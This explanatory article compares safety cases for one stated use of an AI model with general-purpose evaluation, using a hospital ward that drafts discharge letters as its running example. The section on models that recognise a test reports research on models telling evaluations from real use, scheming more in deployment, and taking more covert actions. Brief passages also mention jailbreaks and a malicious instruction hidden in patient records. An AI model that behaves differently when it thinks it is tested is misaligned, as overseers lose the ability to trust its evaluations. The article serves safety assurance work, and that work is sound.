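# Safety arguments for a specific use of an AI model, compared with general-purpose model evaluation

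## Safety cases, model evaluations and the difference between them

A purpose-specific safety argument is a reasoned case that an AI model is acceptably safe for one stated use under stated conditions, such as reading road signs for a self-driving car. A general-purpose evaluation measures what a model can do, or tends to do, without reference to any one use. Examples include a model's score on a medical exam and the share of requests for bomb-making instructions that it answers. Purpose-specific arguments come from safety engineering, an older discipline used in industries such as aerospace, rail and nuclear power. General-purpose evaluation comes from machine learning research and from the companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

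Suppose a hospital wants a large language model to draft discharge letters on one ward. A discharge letter tells the patient's family doctor what the hospital found, which medicines the patient now takes and what should happen next. A hospital doctor will read, correct and sign each draft. The developer has published the model's exam scores, but the hospital still has to decide whether to use the model.

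### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The argument supports this main claim with a chain of smaller claims, and the smallest claims rest on evidence such as test results, design analyses or incident records. *Safety cases for digital health innovations* (Sujan and Habli, 2021) compares the safety case, which explains what the evidence shows and where it is weak, to the discussion section of a research paper.

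Most safety cases are arguments about hazards. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) defines a hazard as a situation that could lead to harm, and gives the example of a syringe pump running at the wrong dosage rate. On the ward, a signed letter with the wrong dose of a blood thinner is a hazard, and the harm is the bleed that may follow if neither the family doctor nor the pharmacist notices the error.

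A hazard can arise even when nothing has broken. Sujan and Habli discuss smart infusion pumps, which check each dose against a digital library of drugs. If hospitals do not standardise those libraries, a doctor can misjudge a drug's concentration even though the pump works as its maker intended. Engineers in the car industry call this concern the safety of the intended function. A model that drafts letters could raise the same concern. If its letters are nearly always right, busy doctors may start signing them without reading them.

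*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. By this definition, a misspelt ward name in every tenth letter carries almost no risk, while a wrong dose of blood thinner in one letter in ten thousand may carry a good deal.

The word "acceptably" still has to be defined. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025) defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI", and treats acceptability as a social judgement in which the people who bear the risk, or regulators on their behalf, should take part. British law has a working rule that dates from a 1949 court case over the death of a National Coal Board employee. An operator must keep reducing a risk until the money and effort needed to reduce it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Engineers call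 this rule ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". It applies to risks that are neither too great for any operator to run nor too small to need further work. Testing a model cannot by itself show that a risk is acceptable, because that depends partly on what else the hospital could have done and how much money and effort it would have taken.

### Writing the argument down

Safety cases can run to several hundred pages, which makes a missing step in the argument easy to overlook. The Goal Structuring Notation, which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s, lays the argument out as a diagram. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines its elements. A goal is a claim. A strategy explains how a set of lower goals supports the goal above them. A context supplies the definitions or information that fix a claim's scope.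 An assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported, and a solution refers to an item of evidence. A justification explains why the author chose a particular claim or strategy.

A very small case for the discharge letters, written out in words, might look like this:

- Goal 1: The model is acceptably safe for drafting discharge letters on Ward 7.
  - Context: Ward 7 treats adults with general medical conditions, and a doctor reads and signs every letter.
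  - Strategy: Argue that the hospital has controlled each hazard on its hazard list.
    - Assumption: The list contains every credible hazard.
    - Goal 2: Wrong medicines or doses appear in signed letters no more often than the hospital's limit allows.
      - Solution: Report of a pharmacist's comparison of signed letters with medication charts.
    - Goal 3: Signed letters leave out necessary follow-up appointments no more often than the hospital's limit allows.
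      - Solution: Report of an audit of signed letters against the patients' notes.

According to the diagram, Goal 1 is true if Goals 2 and 3 are true, and each report is enough to establish the goal above it. A context applies to everything beneath it, so the pharmacist's letters have to come from wards like Ward 7 and from doctors who read the drafts. Even a flawless result from a children's ward would not support Goal 2.

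The assumption is an obvious one for a critic to challenge. A nurse might point out that doctors often change a prescription in the last hour before a patient goes home, after the model has written its draft. If that hazard is not on the list, the assumption is false and the argument no longer supports Goal 1, even though every test result is still valid.

An argument can be unsound even when it is drawn as a diagram. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group warns that the notation only documents what an author asserts, and recommends that reviewers argue against those assertions. Claim trees serve the same purpose as the notation with fewer symbols, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*.

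### From nuclear plants to machine learning

The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases first. After a fire at the Windscale nuclear site in 1957, the Nuclear Installations Act of 1959, revised in 1965, introduced licensing, which included a duty to produce a safety case. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) traces how other industries followed, often after their own disasters. The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 men. The railways got their regulations in 1994, during privatisation and after fatal accidents at King's Cross and Clapham. The Ministry of Defence added safety cases to its main safety standard in 1996.

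A change in how Britain regulated dangerous work lay behind this. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002), a history by an offshore safety regulator, contrasts two rules for factories. Regulations of 1965 barred anyone from using a power press after its tools were set until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device. The Factories Act of 1961 required only that "every dangerous part of machinery shall be securely fenced", and left the method to the factory. When a rule sets only a goal, somebody has to show that the chosen method works, and they do this in a safety case. The company that creates the risk writes the case. An independent regulator challenges it and can stop the activity if the case is poor.

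Safety cases are widely used, but it is hard to say whether they prevent accidents. Sujan and colleagues found that industries had adopted them because the idea seemed sensible, without empirical evidence that they worked better than other forms of regulation. In civil aviation, safety cases are common in air traffic control, but the rules for certifying aircraft do not require them, and aircraft still have an extremely low accident rate. According to Wilkinson, the main benefit comes from the work of preparing a safety case. In one encouraging but anecdotal example, an oil company writing its own discovered long stretches of pressure-relief pipe without emergency shutdown valves and spent about £6 million fixing the problem.

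Safety engineers can check conventional software against a detailed specification. Machine learning models are harder to check because they learn their behaviour from examples, and for a task like recognising a stop sign in the rain, nobody can write the full specification. In 2021, a group at York introduced a method for this problem called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which builds a safety case alongside the model. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) applies AMLAS to a road-sign detector. The paper mainly covers narrow models like this one. Other researchers and the leading AI companies began to extend safety cases to large language models in 2024.

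### What general-purpose evaluations measure

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review written with guidance from over 100 independent experts, describes general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. A developer cannot know everything people will do with such a model, so it tests the model broadly.

The most familiar test is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks make models easy to compare because every model faces the same tasks. A medical exam used as a benchmark, for example, gives a single percentage. In red teaming, experts attack the model to find its weaknesses. They may look for jailbreaks, which are wordings that get a model to comply with a request its training should make it refuse.

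Dangerous-capability tests check whether a model could give serious help to someone planning mass harm, or could itself do something hazardous, such as acquiring computing resources to run more copies of itself. In 2024 Google DeepMind set out "critical capability levels" for such tests. These included the ability to help a non-expert develop a known biological threat and the ability to fully automate cyberattacks. The company's tests were meant to detect when a model was approaching such a level, early enough for researchers to prepare safeguards. McDermid and colleagues also count field tests under realistic conditions and long-term studies of a model's impact among the usual forms of evaluation. These are closer to actual use, though developers usually keep field tests under controlled conditions.

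Good results on such tests only partly carry over to practice. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* quotes the 2026 report: "Benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict real-world utility or risk". The report's press release, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), adds that some models can distinguish an evaluation from real deployment and alter their behaviour accordingly. This weakens any test a model can recognise, including tests run by a hospital itself.

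### Two claims about the same model

Suppose the model on Ward 7 scored 95% on a medical licensing exam. The developer's claim and the hospital's claim then look like this.

| | "This model scores 95% on a medical exam" | "This model is acceptably safe for drafting discharge letters on this ward" |
|---|---|---|
| Question it answers | How many of these exam questions does the model get right? | Is the risk to these patients low enough, given how the staff will use the drafts? |
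| What it depends on | The model, the questions and the scoring rule | The model, the patient records, the doctors' checks, the patients and the limit on risk |
| Evidence | One run of the exam | A hazard analysis, tests on letters from similar wards, and studies of how well doctors catch errors |
| What would overturn it | A marking error, or exam answers in the training data | A missing hazard, a failed check, or a change in how the ward works |

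A model can do well on a general evaluation without being safe for a specific use, and the reverse is also possible. A model may know the correct dose of every drug in an exam and still drop one item when it copies fourteen medicines from a chart into a letter, because the exam doesn't test copying. A model with a middling score might be safe enough on a ward where letters are short and a pharmacist checks each one. Paterson and colleagues make the same distinction for road-sign detectors. They argue that showing a model performs well or reliably does not show that it is safe, because a safety claim holds only for a particular system, role, environment and set of hazards.

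The exam score could still serve as a solution in the hospital's safety case, supporting a modest goal such as "the model recognises the names of common medicines". A safety case is an argument that may use measurements, including evaluations, so the two conflict only when someone offers an evaluation in place of the argument.

### Upstream and downstream

McDermid and colleagues divide safety work into upstream and downstream. Upstream safety assesses a model before anyone has fixed an application, and falls mostly to the developer. Downstream safety assesses a system in its context of use. Their example is a humanoid robot that might work in a care home or a factory. In the care home it moves among frail people who may step in an unexpected direction, so it needs highly dependable control software and a limit on the force it can apply when it touches someone. In the factory the people most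 at risk are probably the maintenance staff, and the most important safeguard may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work and switch it on again from a safe distance. An engineer who studied only the robot, without knowing where it would be used, could not tell which safeguard mattered more.

Downstream engineers and upstream teams also look for danger differently. Downstream engineers start from a hazard and work back to the faults that could produce it, or start from a fault and work forward to its effects. They then design the system so that no single failure leads to harm, for instance by adding an independent backup. Upstream teams start from the model's capabilities. They test the model, retrain it where it does badly, and add safeguards such as filters on what users may ask. Downstream engineers would not count a critical capability level as a hazard, because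 it does not describe a situation in which a particular person could come to harm.

Even the failure rates are hard to compare. McDermid and colleagues note that safety engineers may aim for fewer than one unsafe failure in a million operations or hours, while jailbreak tests of language models have shown success rates in the tens of percent. They point out that the significance of a jailbreak rate depends on how the model is used. A successful jailbreak matters a great deal if the public can ask the model anything, but much less on Ward 7 if only the hospital's software can send it text. Even then, a malicious instruction hidden in a patient's records could get through.

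Their outline of a complete safety case for an AI system includes both a general-purpose model argument and a purpose-specific one. The general-purpose argument covers dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them, using evaluations and red teaming as its main evidence. The purpose-specific argument covers one task. If the hospital connects the language model to its records so that the model retrieves a patient's notes before it writes, the safety of that arrangement belongs in the purpose-specific argument, however thoroughly the developer has tested the underlying model.

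## Why a stated purpose makes safety easier to argue

Most of the facts that a safety engineer needs depend on what a system is for. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, argue that once a system has a specific purpose, engineers can identify the harms it might cause, quantify them, and use the results to work out how dependable the system has to be. Without a purpose, they can rely only on generic properties of the model.

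To make the full argument, engineers list the hazards, set a tolerable failure rate for each, limit the inputs, measure the outcome that matters, and count the protection from safeguards outside the model.

### Listing the hazards

People who know what a system does and where it is used can foresee many of the ways it could hurt someone. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, suggest asking how a careless or malicious person would do the same job badly. On Ward 7, that means asking how a tired junior doctor might get a discharge letter wrong, such as by copying an old dose, leaving out an allergy or confusing two patients with the same surname. Bloomfield and Rushby's example of a missed hazard is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter that was designed to learn from the people who talked to it. Within a day, users had taught it to post racist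 messages and Microsoft had shut it down.

For a general-purpose model, the same exercise would have to cover every job people might give it and every place they might use it. A stated purpose also rules out some hazards. A system for medical advice never needs to query its language model about how to make a chemical weapon, so its designers can make such queries impossible.

*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that, with a few exceptions, questions about whether a model is safe are meaningless unless they specify a context. For example, a phishing email tricks the reader into opening a harmful link, but the email itself may be an ordinary reminder about a deadline. The harmful part is the page behind the link, which the model has no access to, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

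Their essay is mainly about misuse, and they say the argument applies "less strongly" to accidents and bias. They also accept that it makes sense to study models directly when the worry is that people rely too much on flawed medical advice, which is close to the worry on Ward 7. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it. The case for a stated purpose still holds if the model matters too, because it requires only that context matters a great deal.

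### Setting a tolerable failure rate

For a harm of a given severity, a limit on risk is a limit on how often the harm may happen. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest human performance as a starting point for that limit, but warn that society may tolerate fewer failures from an AI system than from people.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that doctors on the ward who write their own letters make a serious dose error in 1 letter in 500, and the hospital decides that the new arrangement must do no worse. Suppose also that, in a trial, doctors caught three out of every four such errors when they checked the model's drafts. Since one in four errors would reach the signed letters, the drafts can contain four times as many, or up to 1 in 125. The hospital can justify this target for the model with its current error rate and the trial result.

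A general evaluation offers no way to derive such a target. If a model scores 95% on a medical exam, nobody can say whether 5% wrong answers is too many, because a wrong answer on an exam harms no one. Bloomfield and Rushby find the same gap in discussions of "existential risk". People who use the term, they write, imply a need for stronger assurance than aircraft software gets, but then rely on weak methods such as testing and red teaming without tracing how the harm would come about.

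### Limiting the inputs

Driving on a freeway is easier than driving on city streets, so a carmaker can choose to assure its self-driving system for freeways only. Engineers call the conditions in which a system is designed to work its operational design domain, or ODD. Restricting the ODD makes the safety claim easier to support, but as Bloomfield and Rushby point out, the car must then reliably detect when it has left those conditions and stop driving itself. On Ward 7, the equivalent might be software that refuses to draft a letter for a child who has been given a bed there during a busy week.

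Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, explain why a model trained for one task is easier to test. Evaluators know what the model should do and which inputs it will meet, so they can design the test to cover both. Other evaluators can repeat the test with the same data and get the same result. Evaluators of a general-purpose model have none of these advantages. People who later adapt that model, by rewriting its instructions or training it further, can change its behaviour even on what looks like the same task.

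Limiting a language model to one task restores only part of this advantage. The hospital knows what a discharge letter is for and which patients the ward treats. But there is no single correct letter to compare a draft with, the notes are free text that may contain almost anything, and results can change when the software supplier rewords its instructions to the model. Wang and colleagues still class a general-purpose model as general-purpose after further training for one task.

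### Measuring the outcome that matters

The hospital cares about wrong doses in signed letters, and it can count them. A benchmark is usually a proxy for something broader, such as reasoning or harmlessness. Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, looked for evidence of construct validity in language-model benchmarks. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences and used keywords, automated screening and reading by hand to narrow these to 445 articles that presented a benchmark. A team of 29 experts then answered a common set of questions about the articles:

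- 78.2% defined what they were trying to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested.
- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.
- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.
- 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

The review ends in 2024 and covers conference papers, so it leaves out the private tests that AI companies run. Two reviewers reading the same article agreed only moderately, so the percentages are rough. But even on a generous reading, many benchmark makers gave no reason to trust that their benchmarks measure their subject.

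Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) later checked the same thing in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks and comparing how each benchmark ranked the models. If two benchmarks both measure bias, a model that ranks high on one should usually rank high on the other. But the rankings often agreed weakly or not at all for benchmarks of bias, of refusing harmful requests and of detecting unsafe content.

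Scores on BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, correlated more strongly with reasoning than with other measures of bias. One BBQ question describes Maria and John, who often go to the gym together, and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ is often the only bias result companies report for new commercial models.

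They warn that weak agreement does not prove that a benchmark is badly built. Safety may be several different things, and what counts as safe may depend on the task, the user and the setting. If what counts as safe changes with the task, a hospital still has to measure safety on its own task.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how models perform in pre-release tests and in the real world. In one study it describes, language models trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. In another, models with strong benchmark results gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting. Neither study gives an error rate for discharge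 letters, but the first is a useful warning for Ward 7, where someone may well ask the supplier for letters with a kinder tone.

### Models that recognise a test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell a test from real use. The models judged transcripts from a collection of 746, with 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three companies scored highest in its family.

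Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their scores are closer to an upper limit on how well the models would recognize tests unprompted. Other researchers have looked for recognition that does not appear in a model's output. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects several such findings. In one, Anthropic examined the internal activity of its models and found signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems in a coding benchmark and 16% of those in a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share.

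Evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. The researchers found that a model took more covert actions when they suppressed its reasoning about whether it was in a test, and fewer when they added such reasoning. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments on models with publicly available weights, in which adding or removing stated awareness of being tested had at most a small effect on the answers.

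A safety claim based on test results can be false if a model schemes, or secretly works against its developer's wishes, much less often in tests than in real use. Vishwarupe and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a model schemes in 5% of test runs and the safety claim is that it schemes at most 10% of the time. If the rate in real use is 20 percentage points higher than in tests, it is 25% and the claim is false.

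Running the same test more often would not reveal that a model behaves well in tests but badly in real use. Adding some realistic cases would not reveal it either if the evaluator reports only the overall average. For example, a model that behaves well in every test and badly in every real use would score 50% on an equal mix of test-like and realistic cases, the same as a model that behaves well half the time in both.

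Developers can check for signs that a model knows it is being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a developer counting how often its model mentioned being tested, both in safety evaluations and in real traffic. The rates were similar except in a jailbreak test. The developer adds that a model not mentioning a test is no evidence that it is unaware of being tested.

A stated purpose helps here because the evaluator can test the model on the work it will do. According to the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, many safety tests use high-stakes tasks that models probably do not yet meet in real use, so a model has good reason to suspect a test. If the tasks are the same in testing and in use, the model has the same reason to suspect a test in both, so its behaviour in the test still represents its behaviour in use. The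 hospital could test the software on last month's patient records before using it to draft real letters. It would have to keep the details realistic, because if it replaced every name with "Patient A", the model could tell the trial from real use.

### Safe AI and safe use of AI

Engineers can also make a system safer without changing the model. Winther and Fredriksen (2025) use this point in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* to argue that systems such as cars and industrial plants can use AI safely even if nobody can show that the AI itself is safe.

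Winther and Fredriksen's main example is a modern car. AI can run the adaptive cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed to the traffic, while a separate system uses radar and simple rules to avoid collisions. If the AI makes a poor decision, the collision system brakes. The passengers get an uncomfortable ride, but the AI's mistake is now a problem of reliability instead of safety. Engineers still have to show that the collision system works and that the AI cannot interfere with it, but they know how to do both. Winther and Fredriksen add that requiring the AI itself to be safe would restrict designers to techniques they can fully analyse, which would rule out many of the most capable models.

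An evaluation of the model alone does not account for safeguards outside it, such as the radar. In a safety case for a specific purpose, the evidence needed depends on what each part does. The case needs strong evidence about the AI if safety depends on it, but if safety depends on the radar, most of the evidence should be about the radar.

The main safeguard on Ward 7 is a doctor, but Winther and Fredriksen do not cover how people interact with AI. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that people who supervise automation typically either ignore it or trust it completely. In the earlier example, doctors caught three-quarters of the serious dose errors, so the hospital could accept one in every 125 drafts. If, after a year of good drafts, the doctors catch only a quarter, the signed letters will contain 3 serious dose errors in every 500, three times the hospital's limit, even though the model is as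 accurate as before. If the hospital's safety argument relies on the doctors' checks, the hospital has to keep measuring how many errors they catch.

The approach also becomes harder to apply as AI does more of the work. A few lines of conventional code can compare a distance with a limit, but they cannot judge whether a letter fairly describes a patient's stay. Bloomfield and Rushby expect that checking a language model's output will often take more AI, which itself needs assurance. Their extreme case is general-purpose agents that write software or handle correspondence, for which even specifying a correct result is difficult. They still recommend external checks for such agents, but there is no obvious equivalent of the car's simple, well-understood collision system.

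### What a narrower claim leaves unchanged

Stating a purpose in a safety case, such as "for discharge letters on Ward 7", does not change how the model behaves. If the model tends to drop one medicine from a long list, it will still do so. Bloomfield and Rushby say that when a system relies on a language model, its engineers must consider the model's general failings as well as the hazards of the particular use.

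General evaluation can improve the list of hazards in a safety case for a specific use. For example, OpenAI's speech-to-text system Whisper sometimes adds phrases that nobody spoke, and Bloomfield and Rushby note that in medical records this can produce a wrong list of prescribed drugs. An analyst who thought only about transcription might list misheard words but not invented ones. Someone who had studied the model across many uses would be more likely to know that it invents phrases.

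A claim can also be too narrow to be useful. The hospital could easily defend a safety case that covered only patients who take no more than two medicines, but the ward may have few such patients. Staff would then be tempted to use the model for everyone else, whose letters the safety case would not cover.

A stated purpose does not guarantee a complete hazard list either. Many serious accidents happen when parts that each work as specified combine in unexpected ways. Bloomfield and Rushby blame analysts who look only at the machine and the people who interact with it directly. They cite a team that applied a broader method to two systems with clear purposes, one that monitored drug prescriptions and one that recognised faces for criminal investigations. In both, the team found previously unrecognised hazards in the social setting.

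Listing every hazard is harder with language models because people can use them in so many parts of their work. A family doctor might paste the hospital's letter into another AI system for a summary, and that system might drop the warning about a blood thinner. The hospital would have to consider what happens to its letters after they leave the ward to list this hazard. New hazards will keep appearing on a public road or in a chatbot open to anyone. General-purpose evaluation is harder still because evaluators have to anticipate failures in every use. A stated purpose shortens the search for hazards, but the claim that the list is complete is still an assumption.

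### The cost of fifty cases

The main practical objection to safety arguments for specific uses is that every new use needs its own. Suppose a hospital group uses one model for 50 jobs, from discharge letters to translated leaflets and staff rotas. Suppose a full safety case takes 30 person-weeks: 10 to gather evidence about the model, 8 to structure the argument, and 12 to analyse local hazards and run local tests. Fifty separate cases would take 1,500 person-weeks, or more than 33 years for one person working 45 weeks a year.

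Much of that work would be repetition. Engineers can reuse argument patterns, which are standard pieces of argument with gaps for the details of each system. AMLAS, the York method for machine learning, includes a set of these patterns. Winther and Fredriksen also point to safety case templates for whole autonomous systems. If the group gathers the model evidence once and designs the structure once, it spends 18 person-weeks on shared work. Each use might then need 2 weeks to adapt the patterns and 12 for local work.

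The group can also match its effort to the risk. Bloomfield and Rushby would require more confidence where a failure could do more harm, and accept only modest confidence for some uses. For example, if 5 of the 50 uses could cause serious harm, 15 moderate harm and 30 minor harm, the group could spend the full 14 weeks on each of the serious ones, 6 weeks on each moderate one and 1 week on each minor one.

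| Approach | Calculation | Person-weeks |
|---|---|---|
| A separate full case for every use | 50 × 30 | 1,500 |
| Shared evidence and argument patterns | 18 + (50 × 14) | 718 |
| Sharing, with effort matched to risk | 18 + (5 × 14) + (15 × 6) + (30 × 1) | 208 |

These figures are invented, and the lowest total depends on sorting the uses correctly. An appointment reminder with the wrong date could harm a chemotherapy patient, even though reminders look like a minor use. If 20 of the 30 "minor" uses turned out to be serious, the total would rise to 468 person-weeks. Sharing evidence about the model also carries a risk, because a mistake in that evidence would affect all 50 cases.

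Assuring the model for every use at once would still be difficult. Bloomfield and Rushby note that a general-purpose tool faces more demands than any one application, and suggest that it should perhaps meet a higher standard. Suppose the model makes a grave error once in 100,000 outputs and each use produces 2,000 outputs a year. A single use would produce such an error about once in 50 years. Across all 50 uses, the hospital group would have about one a year.

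The developer could not write the 50 cases for its customers either. Wang and colleagues point out that many uses of a general-purpose model are hard or impossible for its developer to foresee. Much of the local work therefore falls to the organisations that use the model, including hospitals that may never have written a safety case.

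## Writing down the purpose and the conditions of use

A safety argument for a specific use starts with a written statement of what the system is for. The statement sets out who will use the system, on which people and with what inputs, as well as which decision the output will influence and which uses are out of bounds. Engineers derive the hazard list and the tests from this statement, so any gap in it carries over to both.

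Britain's medical devices regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), advises software makers on how to state a product's intended purpose. Its guidance, *Crafting an intended purpose in the context of software* (2023), includes the example of a product that looks for diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage. The maker describes it as "monitoring disease progression in patients with diabetes" and alerting users when a patient needs a referral. But the maker trained it only on data from people aged 40 to 70 with type 2 diabetes, so nobody knows how it performs on a teenager with type 1. The description also doesn't make clear whether an optometrist in the community will use it to refer people to a specialist or a hospital consultant will use it to choose a treatment, and each use needs its own evidence.

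The MHRA's improved version is specific enough for a tester to design a trial from it. It names the users (optometrists trained on the software), the patients (adults aged 40 to 70 with confirmed type 2 diabetes), the stage of disease and the compatible scanners. It also commits the maker to software that finds at least 97% of cases and clears at least 88% of people without the disease.

### Intended purpose, context of use and operational design domain

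The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines "intended purpose", the term used in the EU's AI Act, as the use that the provider intends, including "the specific context and conditions of use". The provider's instructions, technical documentation and sales materials all help define this purpose, so an advertisement can widen it. If a brochure for the Ward 7 software showed a doctor asking it for a diagnosis, the supplier would struggle to argue that the software is only meant to draft letters.

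*Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on AI that produces evidence about drugs. Under this guidance, a company first writes down the question that the model will help to answer. The company then describes the model's "context of use", which covers its role (what its output will be used for) and its scope, including whether other evidence will also inform the answer.

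The FDA gives two hypothetical examples. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so everyone in earlier trials stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to rely on a model alone to identify low-risk participants who can go home. For Drug B, a model checks from images whether each vial holds the right volume, but the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample from every batch. A wrong decision would be serious in both cases, but the FDA rates the model risk as high for Drug A and only medium for Drug B because the separate measurements reduce the model's influence.

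Engineers of self-driving vehicles write down the conditions a vehicle is designed to operate in, called its operational design domain (ODD). ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), better known as ISO 34503, sorts these conditions into fixed scenery such as junctions, environmental conditions such as weather, and moving elements such as traffic. Under the standard, limits should be objective, so if a vehicle can handle only light rain, its ODD should specify rainfall of less than 2.5 millimetres an hour. One condition can also depend on another. For example, the top speed could be 70 km/h on dry days and 40 km/h in rain.

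The standard distinguishes the ODD from the "target operational domain", the real conditions where the vehicle will drive. Those conditions may include heavy rain even if the ODD excludes it. On Ward 7, the ODD might cover adults with electronic medication charts. The target domain would also include the occasional child and the paper charts that staff use when the network is down.

| | Intended purpose | Context of use | Operational design domain |
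|---|---|---|---|
| Used by | EU AI Act | FDA draft guidance | ISO 34503 |
| Main question | What does the provider offer the system for? | How much does a decision depend on the model? | In which conditions should the system work? |
| What it may leave unclear | Measurable limits | The surroundings in which people use the model | What people will do with the output |
| Ward 7 example | Drafting discharge letters for doctors to sign | A doctor checks every draft against the medication chart | The patient is 18 or over and has an electronic chart |

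A hospital could put all three into one statement. However, the terms vary between industries. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, explain that Europe's aviation regulator uses "operational domain" for the conditions for a whole system and reserves "ODD" for the AI component.

Leaving a limit out usually makes the claim broader. If a maker does not fully specify the patients, the MHRA assumes the largest possible population. Under the ISO standard, an ODD that lists a general condition such as rainfall without further detail covers every level of rainfall in the standard. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), if a provider presents a general-purpose system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk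 uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, and stricter legal duties will apply.

### Defining the inputs

Engineers also have to state what inputs the model itself will receive. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) shows how to do this for a road-sign detector. Hawkins wrote the example for the British standards body BSI to illustrate an international specification on AI safety in road vehicles.

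Hawkins describes two input spaces. The semantic input space covers what the inputs can be about, such as British road signs in fog, in glare or behind a branch. The syntactic input space covers the form of the data, such as the size and resolution of each image. Software in front of the model can reject images that are too dark, too noisy or damaged by dead pixels, so developers can assume that the model will never receive them. A rejection can also put the vehicle into a safe state.

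An input can be acceptable in one space but not in the other. Hawkins's example uses photographs taken in Germany at the same resolution as the British vehicle's camera. They have the right form, but some show signs that do not exist on British roads, so the developers had to find and remove those photographs. Similarly, a child's medication chart on Ward 7 might have the same data fields as an adult's, so it would pass a format check even though the child is out of scope. With a scanned paper chart for an adult, the patient is in scope but the software may not be able to read the handwriting.

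Writing the semantic space down also shows how much work a broad purpose creates. Hawkins lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. These give 1,728 combinations, though some may not occur in practice. Adding four levels of snow would raise the total to 6,912. Since the example requires data on every viable combination, a carmaker whose cars don't need to drive in snow has a good reason to exclude it.

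### Foreseeable misuse

The AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. On Ward 7, for example, a doctor might ask the letter-drafting software what dose to prescribe, or sign ten drafts at the end of a shift without reading them.

Ruling a use out in the statement of purpose only narrows the safety claim, and people may still use the system that way. If a child's letter gives the wrong dose, the child is in the same danger whether or not the statement covered children. The MHRA therefore requires makers to document foreseeable misuse scenarios when they write the purpose, and to use them in design and risk management.

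In February 2026 the MHRA held a workshop on this problem for medical tools built on language models. *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* describes one such tool, TORTUS, which transcribes consultations and turns them into clinical notes and letters. Participants discussed when such a tool goes from documenting a consultation to influencing the diagnosis. They thought disclaimers were too weak to prevent misuse and suggested technical limits, such as restricting the tool to predefined uses.

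If a regulated tool refuses too many requests, people may turn to a general-purpose chatbot with no such limits. A hospital that blocks questions about doses should therefore expect some doctors to ask a chatbot on their phones, and should give them an approved place to look up doses.

### From "supports clinicians" to a usable statement

Suppose the supplier first says only that the Ward 7 software "supports clinicians". That could mean anything from booking porters to choosing antibiotics, so nobody could list the software's hazards. Each revision below adds one kind of detail and reveals new hazards.

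| Detail added | Hazards that become visible |
|---|---|
| **Task:** drafts hospital discharge letters | The letter gives a wrong dose, leaves out an appointment or includes an invented diagnosis. |
| **Inputs:** uses the electronic medication chart, ward notes and test results available when a doctor requests the draft | A blood result arrives after the draft. Someone has filed another patient's note in the record. |
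| **Patients:** adults going home from Ward 7 | A child is in an adult bed. A patient goes to a care home, where staff give medicines directly from the letter. |
| **User and check:** a doctor who has treated the patient compares every medicine with the chart, then signs | A temporary doctor signs for a patient they have never met. Doctors stop making the comparison. |
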